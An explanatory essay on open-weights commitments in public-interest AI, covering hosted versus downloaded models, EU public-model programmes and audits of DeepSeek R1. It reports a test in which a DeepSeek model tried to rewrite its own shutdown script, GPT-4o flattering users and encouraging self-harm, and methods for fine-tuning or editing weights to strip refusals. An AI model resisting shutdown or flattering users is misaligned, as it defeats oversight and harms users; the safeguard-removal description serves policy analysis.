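# Open-weights commitments in public-interest AI and the objection that they spread dangerous capabilities

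## What it means to release a public model's weights

An open-weights commitment is a promise, or a condition of funding, that anyone will be able to download an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Advocates of public-interest AI often ask governments, universities and foundations to make this promise about the models they pay for, so that people outside the project can inspect, adapt and keep them. Many safety researchers raise the proliferation objection. They argue that releasing a capable model's weights spreads the means of misuse, because anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards and no one can recall the copies.

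A language model turns the text it receives into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of layers. In simplified form, each layer computes *y = f(Wx)*, where *x* is the incoming list, *W* is a table of weights, *f* is a simple fixed function and *y* is the list passed to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training gradually adjusts the weights, using an enormous amount of text, until the predictions become good. The result is a very large file of numbers. People can't tell what the model would help with by reading the file, so they have to run the model and test it.

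Some of these files are easy to download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has the files of a model with 2.8 trillion weights and instructions for running it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that expense and can both run the model and continue training it on their own examples. This further training, known as fine-tuning, needs far less data and computing power than the original training.

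### One request, two routes

Suppose a clerk in a city housing office wants a short summary of a tenant's letter, and the city has hosted access to a model, which means it uses a service whose operator keeps the weights. The clerk logs in, so the operator can identify the account and limit its requests or block it. The letter then goes to the operator's computers, where the operator can read it and keep a record of it, including the tenant's name and rent arrears. A filter can reject the text before it reaches the model. The model may also refuse the request, since developers train models to refuse certain things, and a second filter can hold back the answer. If nothing blocks the request or the answer, the clerk gets a summary in a few seconds.

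After that, the operator can still repair a flaw for every customer at once by swapping in a new version. It can do so without telling anyone, so the city's summaries may change from one month to the next for reasons the city never learns. It can also close the account or retire the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) counts most of these powers as both benefits and risks. For example, monitoring lets an operator catch and shut down misuse, but it also exposes sensitive data to surveillance.

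Suppose the city's IT department downloads the weights instead. Following a few lines of instructions from Moonshot AI, it installs a free program, starts it, and sends requests to an address on the same machine. The letter stays in the building, and there is a log only if the city decides to keep one. The developer doesn't see the letter or know that the clerk exists.

The model's trained habit of declining some requests is part of the weights, so it is included in the release. The operator's filters are not included, because they are separate programs on the operator's computers. The city can write its own filters or use none. It can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and Bengio and colleagues judge that safeguards are much easier to remove from a model with released weights than from a hosted one.

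If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make the city install it. A version that never changes helps a housing office that wants the same letter to get the same treatment every year, but it also leaves a dangerous flaw in place wherever people ignore the correction.

Only the city can switch off its copy. Hugging Face can take down the download page, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has the files can keep using them or post them elsewhere. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, recorded about 410,000 downloads of one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, within a month of its release. One laboratory may download the same files many times, so this is not a count of people, but it gives an idea of how hard it would be to find every copy.

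A downloaded copy of a model runs without the operator's filters, and one recent test gives a rough sense of how much difference those filters make. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test covered one behaviour in one model, and the ratio could be quite different for requests about weapons, for example.

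Under a policy DeepSeek published in December 2026, the company now approves the release of a model's weights separately from its use in the hosted service. Before releasing the weights, it must also test the model without the service's safeguards, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports.

Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek's V3 model needs eight specialised Nvidia H200 processors, which cost about $256,000 at early 2025 prices, excluding servers. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, at one byte per weight and with their usual 20% allowance for working memory, would need about 24 of the same processors, or about $770,000 worth. A small model with eight billion weights can run on a personal computer.

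Most people who want a large open-weight model therefore rent machines or use a company that hosts the model for them. Customers can call Amazon's Ergo model through Amazon's cloud or download it from Hugging Face, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. A hosting company regains most of an operator's powers over its own customers, but it has no power over anyone who runs the public weights elsewhere.

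### From closed to fully open

There are several levels of access between a model that no outsider can use and one that anyone can rebuild. The table uses Bengio and colleagues' scale, with two of its rows merged. An API, in the third row, is a connection through which one program sends requests to another. The examples in the last row come from *Open Language Models*, a lecture on the field by Lambert (2026).

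| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access through an app | Use the model in the operator's own interface | Midjourney v7 |
| Hosted access through an API | Build the model into their own software, and in some cases fine-tune it on the operator's machines | Claude 4 (Anthropic), GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
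| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and retrain the model within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | Study, rebuild and reuse everything under free licences | OLMo (Ai2), Pythia (EleutherAI) |

The sharpest break comes at the fourth row. Above it, the operator can still withdraw what it has granted. From there down it cannot.

News reports and companies often loosely call everything in the lower half "open source". In ordinary software, people who have the source code can see how the program works and rebuild it. People who have only a model's weights can run and alter the model, but they cannot see what text it learned from or repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard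 definition.

Licences also vary. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, while Meta attached restrictive conditions to its Llama models. The OECD's *AI openness* therefore treats openness as a set of separate choices about code, documentation, data and weights. A public body could publish a model's training data and code but withhold the weights, or do the reverse.

### Public AI

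Public AI is AI built or funded for a public purpose, with public access and accountability. The phrase seems to date from June 2023, when the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published "Build AI by the People, for the People" in *Foreign Policy*. The Public AI Network (2024), an advocacy group, credits them with the phrase in a white paper that is now a common reference for the idea.

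The Network objects that a few firms, unaccountable to the public, control a technology that may soon be part of most jobs and transactions. High costs of computing, data and skilled staff keep newcomers out. The Network expects customers to end up locked in, as they did with social media, search engines and app stores. It thinks regulation can slow these firms down but gives citizens no way to steer them. It proposes public investment of the kind that built railways and the BBC, and wants the resulting AI to be available to everyone, free or at cost, controlled by the public, and funded so that it stays in public hands permanently.

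The public AI movement includes Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and the Serpentine gallery in London, which has taken up the term for the arts. The Network points to projects under way in Chicago, Switzerland and Singapore. According to Mozilla, the Swiss project is a national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

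Downloadable weights are one way to meet the Network's demands, and advocates often favour them because a city that holds its own copy cannot lose it to a change of government or a price rise. But the definition of public AI does not require them, since a free hosted service under public control would also provide access and accountability, as a public broadcaster does. An open-weights commitment therefore needs its own justification.

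### Open-weight models in late 2026

A public body that releases a model's weights adds to a large stock of open-weight models, and most of the strongest are Chinese. At the start of December 2026 the leader is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the best closed model. On December 1 Amazon released the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. Amazon has a commercial reason to favor Ergo, but in the results it published with the model (Amazon, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models on eight of nine public tests. Ergo came first on all three tests that Amazon built itself.

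Moonshot AI released the earlier Kimi K3 in July. The other main Chinese families are these:

- GLM, from Z.ai. The Artifacts Hub dates the release of GLM-5.3 to September 4, though Lambert's timeline puts it in August.
- DeepSeek, whose V4.1 Flash model had a new version in October, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, covered.
- Qwen, from Alibaba. TechNode reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, on December 4.

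Amazon's comparison also includes the open-weight models Mistral Large 4 (from the French company Mistral), Muse Spark Open (from Meta) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (from Nvidia). All three scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on every test. Chinese open-weight models also lead in usage. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

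### A promise made before the model exists

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, offered it immediately as a hosted service and promised the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until the weights were released, "open-weight" described an intention, and nobody outside the company could check its figures. The company met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that the files were on Hugging Face. Maier also noted that the announcement was unusual in saying that Moonshot AI had measured how well the model could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and had deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights.

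The company made its promise eleven days ahead, about a finished model that it had already tested. A public body usually has to decide whether to promise to release the weights when it drafts a law or a call for proposals, perhaps years before anyone trains the model. It doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developments in capability can be hard to predict.

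One argument for promising early to release the weights is that universities, small companies and communities that contribute their data may join a project only if they expect to keep what it produces. Another is that a body that puts off the decision can later find reasons to withhold the weights. The advantage of waiting is that a body can move from hosted access to releasing the weights, but cannot go back to hosted access alone.

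## What public AI programmes have promised

Several European programmes and advocacy papers now promise, or ask for, openly released public models. "Open source", "openly available" and "permanently open" can commit a builder to quite different things, so it helps to put five questions to any such text:

- What will the builder release? It may be the weights alone, or also the data and training code that others would need to rebuild the model.
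- Who may have it? The answer may be anyone at all, or only researchers, or only organisations in one country.
- When? A builder may publish the weights on the day its hosted service opens, a year later, or at some date it never names.
- For how long? A promise may cover one model or every successor, and it may include money to keep the model running.
- Can a test result stop it? Suppose the builder discovers before release that its model is good at breaking into hospital computers. The terms may require it to withhold the weights, allow it to, or leave it no way out.

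Even a small release can have access rules that conflict with its licence. The European Commission's translation department has published a language model for work on EU topics, built on an open model from Mistral. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reports that only legal entities based in the EU may obtain it. But the model is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone who has the files alter them and pass them on. A university in Ghent could download the model and repost it for anyone to use without breaking the licence. This hardly matters for a model that handles administrative texts, but a body that used the same arrangement to keep a hazardous model among trusted organisations would lose control of it the first time one of them shared it.

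### Access, accountability and permanence

The Public AI Network's 2024 paper sets three minimum requirements: public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. None of them mentions weights. The Network takes access to mean that people can use the essential tools, and warns that publishing code often doesn't achieve this because distance, language and money also keep people out. One of its models for public AI is a utility like the US Postal Service, which sells a reliable service at a low price.

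Where the Network does discuss open releases, it treats them as a necessity. A builder without public computing power cannot afford to run a service for everyone, so it has to release its model openly for the public to use it at all. The builder still depends on outside funding, while the companies that host the model make money from it. The Network draws this from a seminar on GPT-SW3, a Swedish public model. If a government paid for the computing, this reason for releasing the weights would no longer apply.

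A better argument for open weights is that their release is permanent. The Network recalls that start-ups such as Twitter and Reddit offered nearly free access to what looked like public spaces. Users put billions of hours into them, and then the owners closed them off to earn a return. Nobody can close off a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Accountability, though, is a reason not to release weights. The Network wants the public to have ultimate control, and it expects public developers to leave out harmful features, for example by adding guardrails against tasks that often serve disinformation campaigns. Once the weights are released, no public body controls the copies, and anyone can train the guardrails away. The Network does not rank its three requirements, so a developer who cannot satisfy both permanence and accountability has to choose between them.

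### The capstone model

One governance principle in *Public AI – White Paper* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) is that builders should release a model's weights, architecture and documentation under open-source licences, so that anyone can use, study, modify and redistribute them. They should also release the training data where possible. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the paper with support from Open Future, a think tank that works on digital commons.

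The paper's main proposal for models is that governments prioritise at least one "capstone model", a "permanently open, democratically governed model". It is meant to stay at or near the frontier, the level of the most capable existing models. Universities, companies and public agencies would use it directly or derive smaller, specialised models from it. Because the model is meant to be permanent, Sieker and colleagues want governments to fund its long-term running costs as well as its training.

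In the same chapter, they reject an expensive race to build the largest and most capable models. They consider such a race unrealistic and unsustainable without far more public computing power, and warn that new breakthroughs at commercial laboratories could quickly make a public model obsolete. They also want governments to treat AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence.

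It is hard to see how a model could stay near the frontier without joining the race. The two aims might be compatible if the proposal only requires that such a model exist, whoever builds it. Sieker and colleagues say that open-source standards matter more than the model's country of origin, so a European government could in principle adopt and maintain a model from elsewhere. But they also want the model to be fully open, and the strongest open-weight models are released without their training data. Somebody would therefore have to pay to train a capstone model from scratch, and again each time the frontier advanced.

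The recommendation includes no test that the model must pass before release. Sieker and colleagues call for robust risk assessment and for public money for safety tools, among them Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Safety Institute, but they don't link these measures to the decision to release the model. If tests with Inspect showed that the finished capstone model could help someone make a weapon, the builder would have no guidance in the recommendation on whether to release it anyway.

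### The gradient of publicness

The same paper offers funders a scale for judging projects, the "gradient of publicness". It rates a project on its public attributes (mainly whether people can get at it and reuse it), its public functions (whether it serves public goals) and public control. The six levels, with the paper's own examples, run from least to most public:

1. Components that a company shares, such as PyTorch, Meta's software for building AI models.
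2. Company-run infrastructure with a public purpose, such as Hugging Face.
3. Public computing, such as the EU's AI Factories.
4. Publicly provided components, such as Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech.
5. Complete public AI systems that rely on commercial computing, such as OLMo.
6. Complete public AI systems on public computers, such as Spain's ALIA.

OLMo, a fully open model from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is one level below the top because Ai2 trained it on Google's machines and offers it through Google's cloud. ALIA, which covers Spanish and four of Spain's other official languages, is at the top level. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained it on its own supercomputer, MareNostrum 5. Apertus, the Swiss public model, would presumably also be at the top. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre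 released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026.

Sieker and colleagues designed the gradient to assess how far a project depends on large companies, and it is useful for that. It is a poor guide to whether a particular model should be released, because a public body that withheld the weights of a dangerous model would score lower on public attributes, and the score would not show why.

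### Advocates with other priorities

Besides the Public AI Network's paper, Sieker and colleagues draw on two other proposals. The Mozilla Foundation's 2024 paper calls for open public goods at every layer of AI, from computing to finished models, and for a system in which "no single entity", whether a large company or a national government, can decide AI's future alone. Open weights suit that aim very well because they spread control so widely that no one can take it back. But someone must have the authority to enforce a rule against dangerous releases, and Mozilla distrusts that kind of power.

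The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, makes a national security case for public AI. It wants the US government to fund, own and operate AI systems, from the hardware up, and to regulate the dominant private companies like utilities, with limits on foreign ownership and control. Of all these proposals, this one has the least use for an open-weights commitment, because a government-run service can reach the whole public without releasing weights, and downloadable weights would also reach the foreign governments that worry the group.

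In 2024, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large AI companies, published an essay by Zuzanna Warso on public digital infrastructure. Sieker and colleagues draw on it in advising governments to stay out of an AI race driven by commercial interests and not to fixate on speculative future needs. A government that followed this advice would build modest models for known uses, and the proliferation objection would be much weaker against such models.

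### What European builders have released so far

Public AI developers in Europe have mostly been open with small models. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium developing models for European languages, promises that they will be "truly open", including the data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. It released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on December 3, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, reports that the consortium published everything it had promised, along with the training logs and copies of the model saved during training, which researchers can use to follow how it learned. The consortium trained the model on 1,024 processors of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

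The model has about 9.1 billion weights, and the file is about 18 gigabytes, roughly the size of a few films. OpenEuroLLM describes an earlier version as a work-in-progress research artifact on that version's page. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a similar release by another European project, which published two versions of its model, the model's multilingual training text from the web, and the code for training and evaluation.

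Neither release seems to have required anyone to decide what to do about a dangerous result. That probably matters little for models of these sizes, because much stronger ones are already free to download.

### From 30 billion weights to 400 billion

The EU's competitions have set stricter requirements for openness as the models have grown. In the Large AI Grand Challenge, the winning teams got time on European supercomputers and had twelve months to train a model with at least 30 billion weights. They then had to release the model under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. A team with a worrying model could therefore comply by publishing a paper and withholding the weights, though whoever wrote the rule may not have been thinking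 of dangerous capabilities.

The successor, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, appears to have removed this option. Cineca, the Italian computing centre that houses the Leonardo supercomputer, lists the main conditions in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026). The model must have at least 400 billion weights and comply fully with the EU's AI Act and with open science principles, "including open weights and architecture". A private company must lead the project. The single winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputer network, for one year. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes the aim as a model that outperforms state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks.

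The European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, on June 19, 2026. It expects an openly available model that performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two large models that Domyn has already built, with 263 billion and 355 billion weights, and mentions defence and finance among the industries that want such specialised systems. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports, gives the EUROPA model's planned size as about 500 billion weights and its release date as 2027.

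The Commission asked for open weights at least ten months before anyone could obtain them. Moonshot AI promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro eleven days ahead of release, after it had tested the model.

None of these announcements mentions a test result that could stop EUROPA's release. The detailed rules are in the competition's Guide for Applicants, which should include any such condition. The announced terms do contain one indirect safeguard, the duty to comply with the AI Act. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk", whose developers must evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they find.

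It is not obvious that EUROPA will fall into this group. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the training computation is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of weights that the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces of text (words or parts of words) in the training. The competition encourages a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the weights work on any one piece, so *N* can be far below the total of 500 billion. Domyn trained a small model released in October, Domyn Edge, on 13 trillion pieces. With the same amount of text, EUROPA would cross the line only if *N* were above about 128 billion, or a quarter of its weights. Many mixture models use a much smaller share. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses about a twentieth.

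Domyn may well train on more text, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but the EU could still end up with a flagship "frontier" model that its own law does not automatically treat as one. If EUROPA does qualify as a systemic risk, it is unclear whether the duty to reduce risks would override a promise of open weights.

The table sets the commitments side by side. The last column gives only what the announcements and recommendations themselves contain.

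| Commitment | What | For whom | When | For how long | Can a test result stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI requirements (2024) | Essential tools and public goods, with no rule on weights | Everyone, free or at cost | No date | In perpetuity | Harmful features may be left out; no test tied to release |
| Capstone model (2025) | Weights, code, data and documentation | Everyone | No date | Permanently, with running costs paid | No condition given |
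| Large AI Grand Challenge | A model or research findings | Non-commercial users, if the team releases the model | After twelve months' work | Not stated | A team can publish findings instead |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026) | Weights and architecture | Anyone | Expected 2027 | Not stated; covers one model | No condition given, apart from the AI Act |
| OpenEuroLLM | Models, data, code, documentation and metrics | Anyone | First model December 2026 | Covers a series of models | No condition given |
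| EU translation department's model | Weights of two versions | Organisations based in the EU | Already released | Perpetual licence | Too late |

Public programmes are not unusual in lacking a clear rule for releasing model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how developers release advanced open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release them. It recommends releasing models in tiers, with access widening as the developer shows that wider access is safe. Some companies have begun to write their own release rules. DeepSeek's policy of approving weights separately is more explicit than anything in the EU's announcements.

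### Permanent and near the frontier

"Permanently open" can mean that existing copies stay free to use. Any release under an ordinary open licence achieves this, and the promise covers only one model, whose abilities the builder can test before release. It can also mean that someone maintains the model and pays for the computers that run it, which costs money but adds little danger.

The capstone proposal requires a third meaning. A model that never changes soon falls behind, so a permanently open model can stay near the frontier only if its builder keeps releasing replacements. The government would be promising to release the weights of models that nobody has designed yet, with whatever abilities frontier models have by then.

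If a public model always trails the best model in the world by *L* months, it will gain any dangerous ability *L* months after that ability first appears elsewhere. Without a stopping rule, the builder will then release a model with that ability, so trailing the frontier delays the release but does not prevent it.

The risk added by a public programme's promise to release its weights depends on what other developers release. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best closed one. If the public model were a year behind, companies would usually have released open weights with similar abilities nine months earlier, and the public release would add little. But if companies withheld their weights because they judged an ability too dangerous, the public programme, bound by its promise, could be the first to release that ability openly.

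Supporters of a capstone model could reply that this is also when the public would need it most, since the best AI would then be available only on terms set by a few companies and their governments. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), for example, recounts how the US government, citing national security, cut off Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, the month the Commission chose EUROPA. OpenAI also agreed to hold back its newest model. The controls ended within weeks, but European users had no say in when they began or ended. A public model that people had already downloaded would have kept working throughout, but for the same reason no European government could have suspended it if the danger had been real.

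For now, public models are far from testing either argument. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, about 300 times as many as Prelude 9B and 40 times as many as the larger of the first two Apertus models. Even EUROPA, at its planned size, would have less than a fifth as many as Kimi. The number of weights is only a rough guide to ability, since better data and training can make a small model outperform an older large one, but the Commission chose it as the measure for its competition. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, says that Europe has the technical resources and expertise but needs more investment, 葉 reports.

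EUROPA could therefore arrive in 2027 well behind the frontier and raise few new dangers. A funder could then release it with little worry and, encouraged by the result, reuse the same wording in the call for its successor. If the successor reached the frontier, that wording would no longer be suitable, because the builder would have promised to release the weights without any agreed way to withhold them.

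## Deciding which purposes need downloadable weights

Advocates want the weights of public models released for several reasons: transparency, accountability, independent research, adaptation to local languages and private data, independence from suppliers, permanence, and the dispersal of power. A funder who treats these as one argument may release a model's weights to everyone when giving fifty auditors logins would have met the need.

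It therefore helps to ask what is the least access each purpose needs. There are at least two options between ordinary hosted access and public weights. One is structured access, in which approved people work with the model in depth, for example with its filters switched off. The other is to give copies to a few chosen institutions, such as a hospital or another country's computing centre, under a contract that forbids them to pass the files on. Each extra copy adds a place where someone could steal the weights, but the builder still knows who has them.

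A purpose calls for an open-weights commitment only if narrower access would not serve it. Narrower access can fail because it is technically inadequate or, as in most of the hard cases, because the people who control it won't grant it to those who need it.

### Transparency

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the operator's filters, ask it the same question thousands of times, record the numbers that pass between its layers, and change some weights to see what happens. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. R1 avoids topics that are politically sensitive in China, and users of DeepSeek's app could not tell whether the cause was the model's training or a filter on the company's servers. The app does have such filters, which interrupt or overwrite answers, according to *Six misconceptions about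 large language models* (2026). Outsiders cannot distinguish the effects of filters from the model's own behaviour in a closed system.

Because R1's weights can be downloaded, researchers could test whether its censorship is built into them. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) took topics from articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, gathered questions about them from Reddit and Twitter, and had another model write more. To exclude ordinary safety refusals, they removed every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe. They then kept only the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030 in English. On 97% of these, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and it refused the rest outright. The censorship persists in privately run copies, so at least part of it is in the weights. The study does not show how often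 R1 censors, because the researchers kept only questions that it censored.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant details about who the code was for affected the security of R1's code. CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of the instructions, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model judged whether the code was secure, and it was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person had also scored. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without an added phrase and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. With 121 versions, a few would differ by chance, but mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.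 CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so DeepSeek's filters cannot explain the result.

CrowdStrike could not establish the reason. It suspects that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese content rules, and that the model came to associate certain names with bad things, which made its code worse. Testing this idea would require training records, because the weights do not show how they were produced. If a developer keeps copies of a model from successive stages of training, a researcher can run the same tasks on each copy, find the stage at which the gap appears, and check what data the model was training on then. OpenEuroLLM published such copies, along with its logs, for Prelude 9B.

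Saved copies are themselves weights, so a builder that withholds the finished model would have to share them only with auditors. It can still publish the logs, a description of the data, and an account of who decided what. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in the Open Technology Institute report *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, count such information as part of openness, including the threats a developer foresaw and what it did about them. They think this information can help explain how biases enter a model, which the weights alone may not show.

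Neither audit of R1 strictly needed a public release, only an unfiltered connection to the model and permission to send many requests. Some studies need even less access, as long as the operator displays the model's reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant words.

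Without public weights, American researchers would have needed an invitation from DeepSeek to study its censorship, and it is hard to imagine DeepSeek offering one. A public body can avoid this problem by letting someone else, such as a parliament or a national audit office, choose the auditors and guarantee them access. Public weights would still allow audits by people nobody thought to appoint, and an official audit might never have looked for something like the strange effect on R1's code.

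### Accountability

The public can hold someone responsible for a model only if somebody has a duty to respond when an outsider finds a fault, has the power to repair it, and faces a penalty for doing nothing. Public weights help outsiders find faults because anyone can inspect the model, but they don't create the duty to respond, and they make repairs harder.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, says that "Access is not governance." It responds to the view that cheap chatbots from large companies already give the public what it needs. It also criticizes reliance on open models hosted by companies, because a company can stop hosting a model or change its terms. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, so this criticism comes from within the public AI movement.

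Tan and colleagues argue that weights do nothing by themselves. Somebody has to pay for computers, adapt the model, connect it to other software and keep the service running, and at present a few companies do most of this. They therefore want publicly accountable institutions, such as national laboratories, universities and public utilities, to host and maintain open models, in addition to the weights being open. Still, if the accountability comes from the institution that runs the service, a public body can provide much of it without releasing the weights.

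Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The testers found these problems without the weights. OpenAI was free to ignore the testers, but a law could require a public operator to act on such findings.

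Released models tend to pass through more hands, and Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to work out who is accountable for harm. Suppose a consortium trains a model, a start-up fine-tunes it for legal letters, a volunteer shrinks it to run on cheaper machines, and a contractor installs it in a city housing office. The model then drafts an eviction notice with the wrong date. The tenant can hardly pursue the volunteer. The city should answer for the notice, whoever built the model, and holding it to account depends on housing law and a working appeals process.

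One good argument for public weights here is that the public body may itself be at fault. An agency that has spent years on a model will not want to find that the model treats some tenants unfairly. Tan and colleagues take up the related worry that public AI will be inefficient and easy for special interests to capture, and reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. These examples show that public bodies can build things, but not that they will admit when something they built doesn't work. Outside auditors reduce the problem, provided the agency can't choose them or suppress their reports.

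### Independent research

Casper and colleagues say that R1's release enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Some researchers modified the model as well as testing it, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes two ways they did this. One was to fine-tune R1 on factual answers to the questions it had avoided. The other was to look for the weights most closely associated with censorship and alter or remove them. Both produced versions that answered the political questions and kept most of R1's other abilities. These experiments showed that the censorship was part of the trained model and that people could remove it without training a new one, which prompts could not have shown. The same methods can remove a refusal to help with weapons, so the proliferation objection applies to this purpose more than to most.

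Researchers can study a model's internals without having their own copy. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers read and alter their internal computations. Tan and colleagues present it as a way to spare researchers the cost of their own hardware. The design does not require the weights to be public, so a government could offer the same access to a model it had decided to withhold. This might be more useful than a download to a university that lacks the hardware to run the model.

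Unplanned work is the main thing such a service cannot provide. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, recalls in *Europe and Open Source AI* that when Meta's Llama model became widely available in 2023, individuals made rapid and unexpected progress in running it on small devices, partly because they had no large machines. An approval committee could not have identified these people beforehand, and many of them would probably never have applied. Losing such work is a real drawback of structured access, though a smaller one for research into hazardous abilities, where few people would want amateurs experimenting freely.

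### Local languages and private data

One of the most popular reasons for public AI is to serve small languages better. Sweden first trained GPT-SW3, its public model, because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and the other Nordic languages, according to Tan and colleagues. But a publisher can have a model fine-tuned on Swedish newspapers without downloading the weights. It can send the text to the operator, which trains a separate version on its own machines and offers it through the hosted service.

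This works as long as the operator cooperates. The operator may not offer the method a researcher wants, or may decide that a language with 20,000 speakers isn't worth supporting. If the community falls out with the operator, it can't take its adapted version elsewhere. A public body could write rules to cover most of these problems, including a duty to accept small languages. Releasing the weights makes such rules unnecessary, and is usually the simpler option for small models.

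Private data is a stronger reason for a local copy. The OECD mentions healthcare and national security as fields in which institutions may consider their data too sensitive to share with any outside company. A hospital that wants to train a model on its patient records may be unable to send them anywhere, in which case it needs the weights so that it can train the model locally. That doesn't mean everyone needs them. A contract for one copy would serve the hospital just as well as a public release, although this wouldn't work for a small clinic that cannot afford lawyers to negotiate the contract.

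Local copies also make the public model harder to improve. Tan and colleagues point out that developers improve their models using the questions people ask and the corrections they make, but when every institution runs its own copy, this information stays scattered among them. A hospital's records should stay where they are, but a library's readers may be better off using a shared public chatbot and agreeing to let it learn from their questions.

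### The access suspension of June 2026

Independence from suppliers became much more urgent in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its strongest models. The company had released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working.

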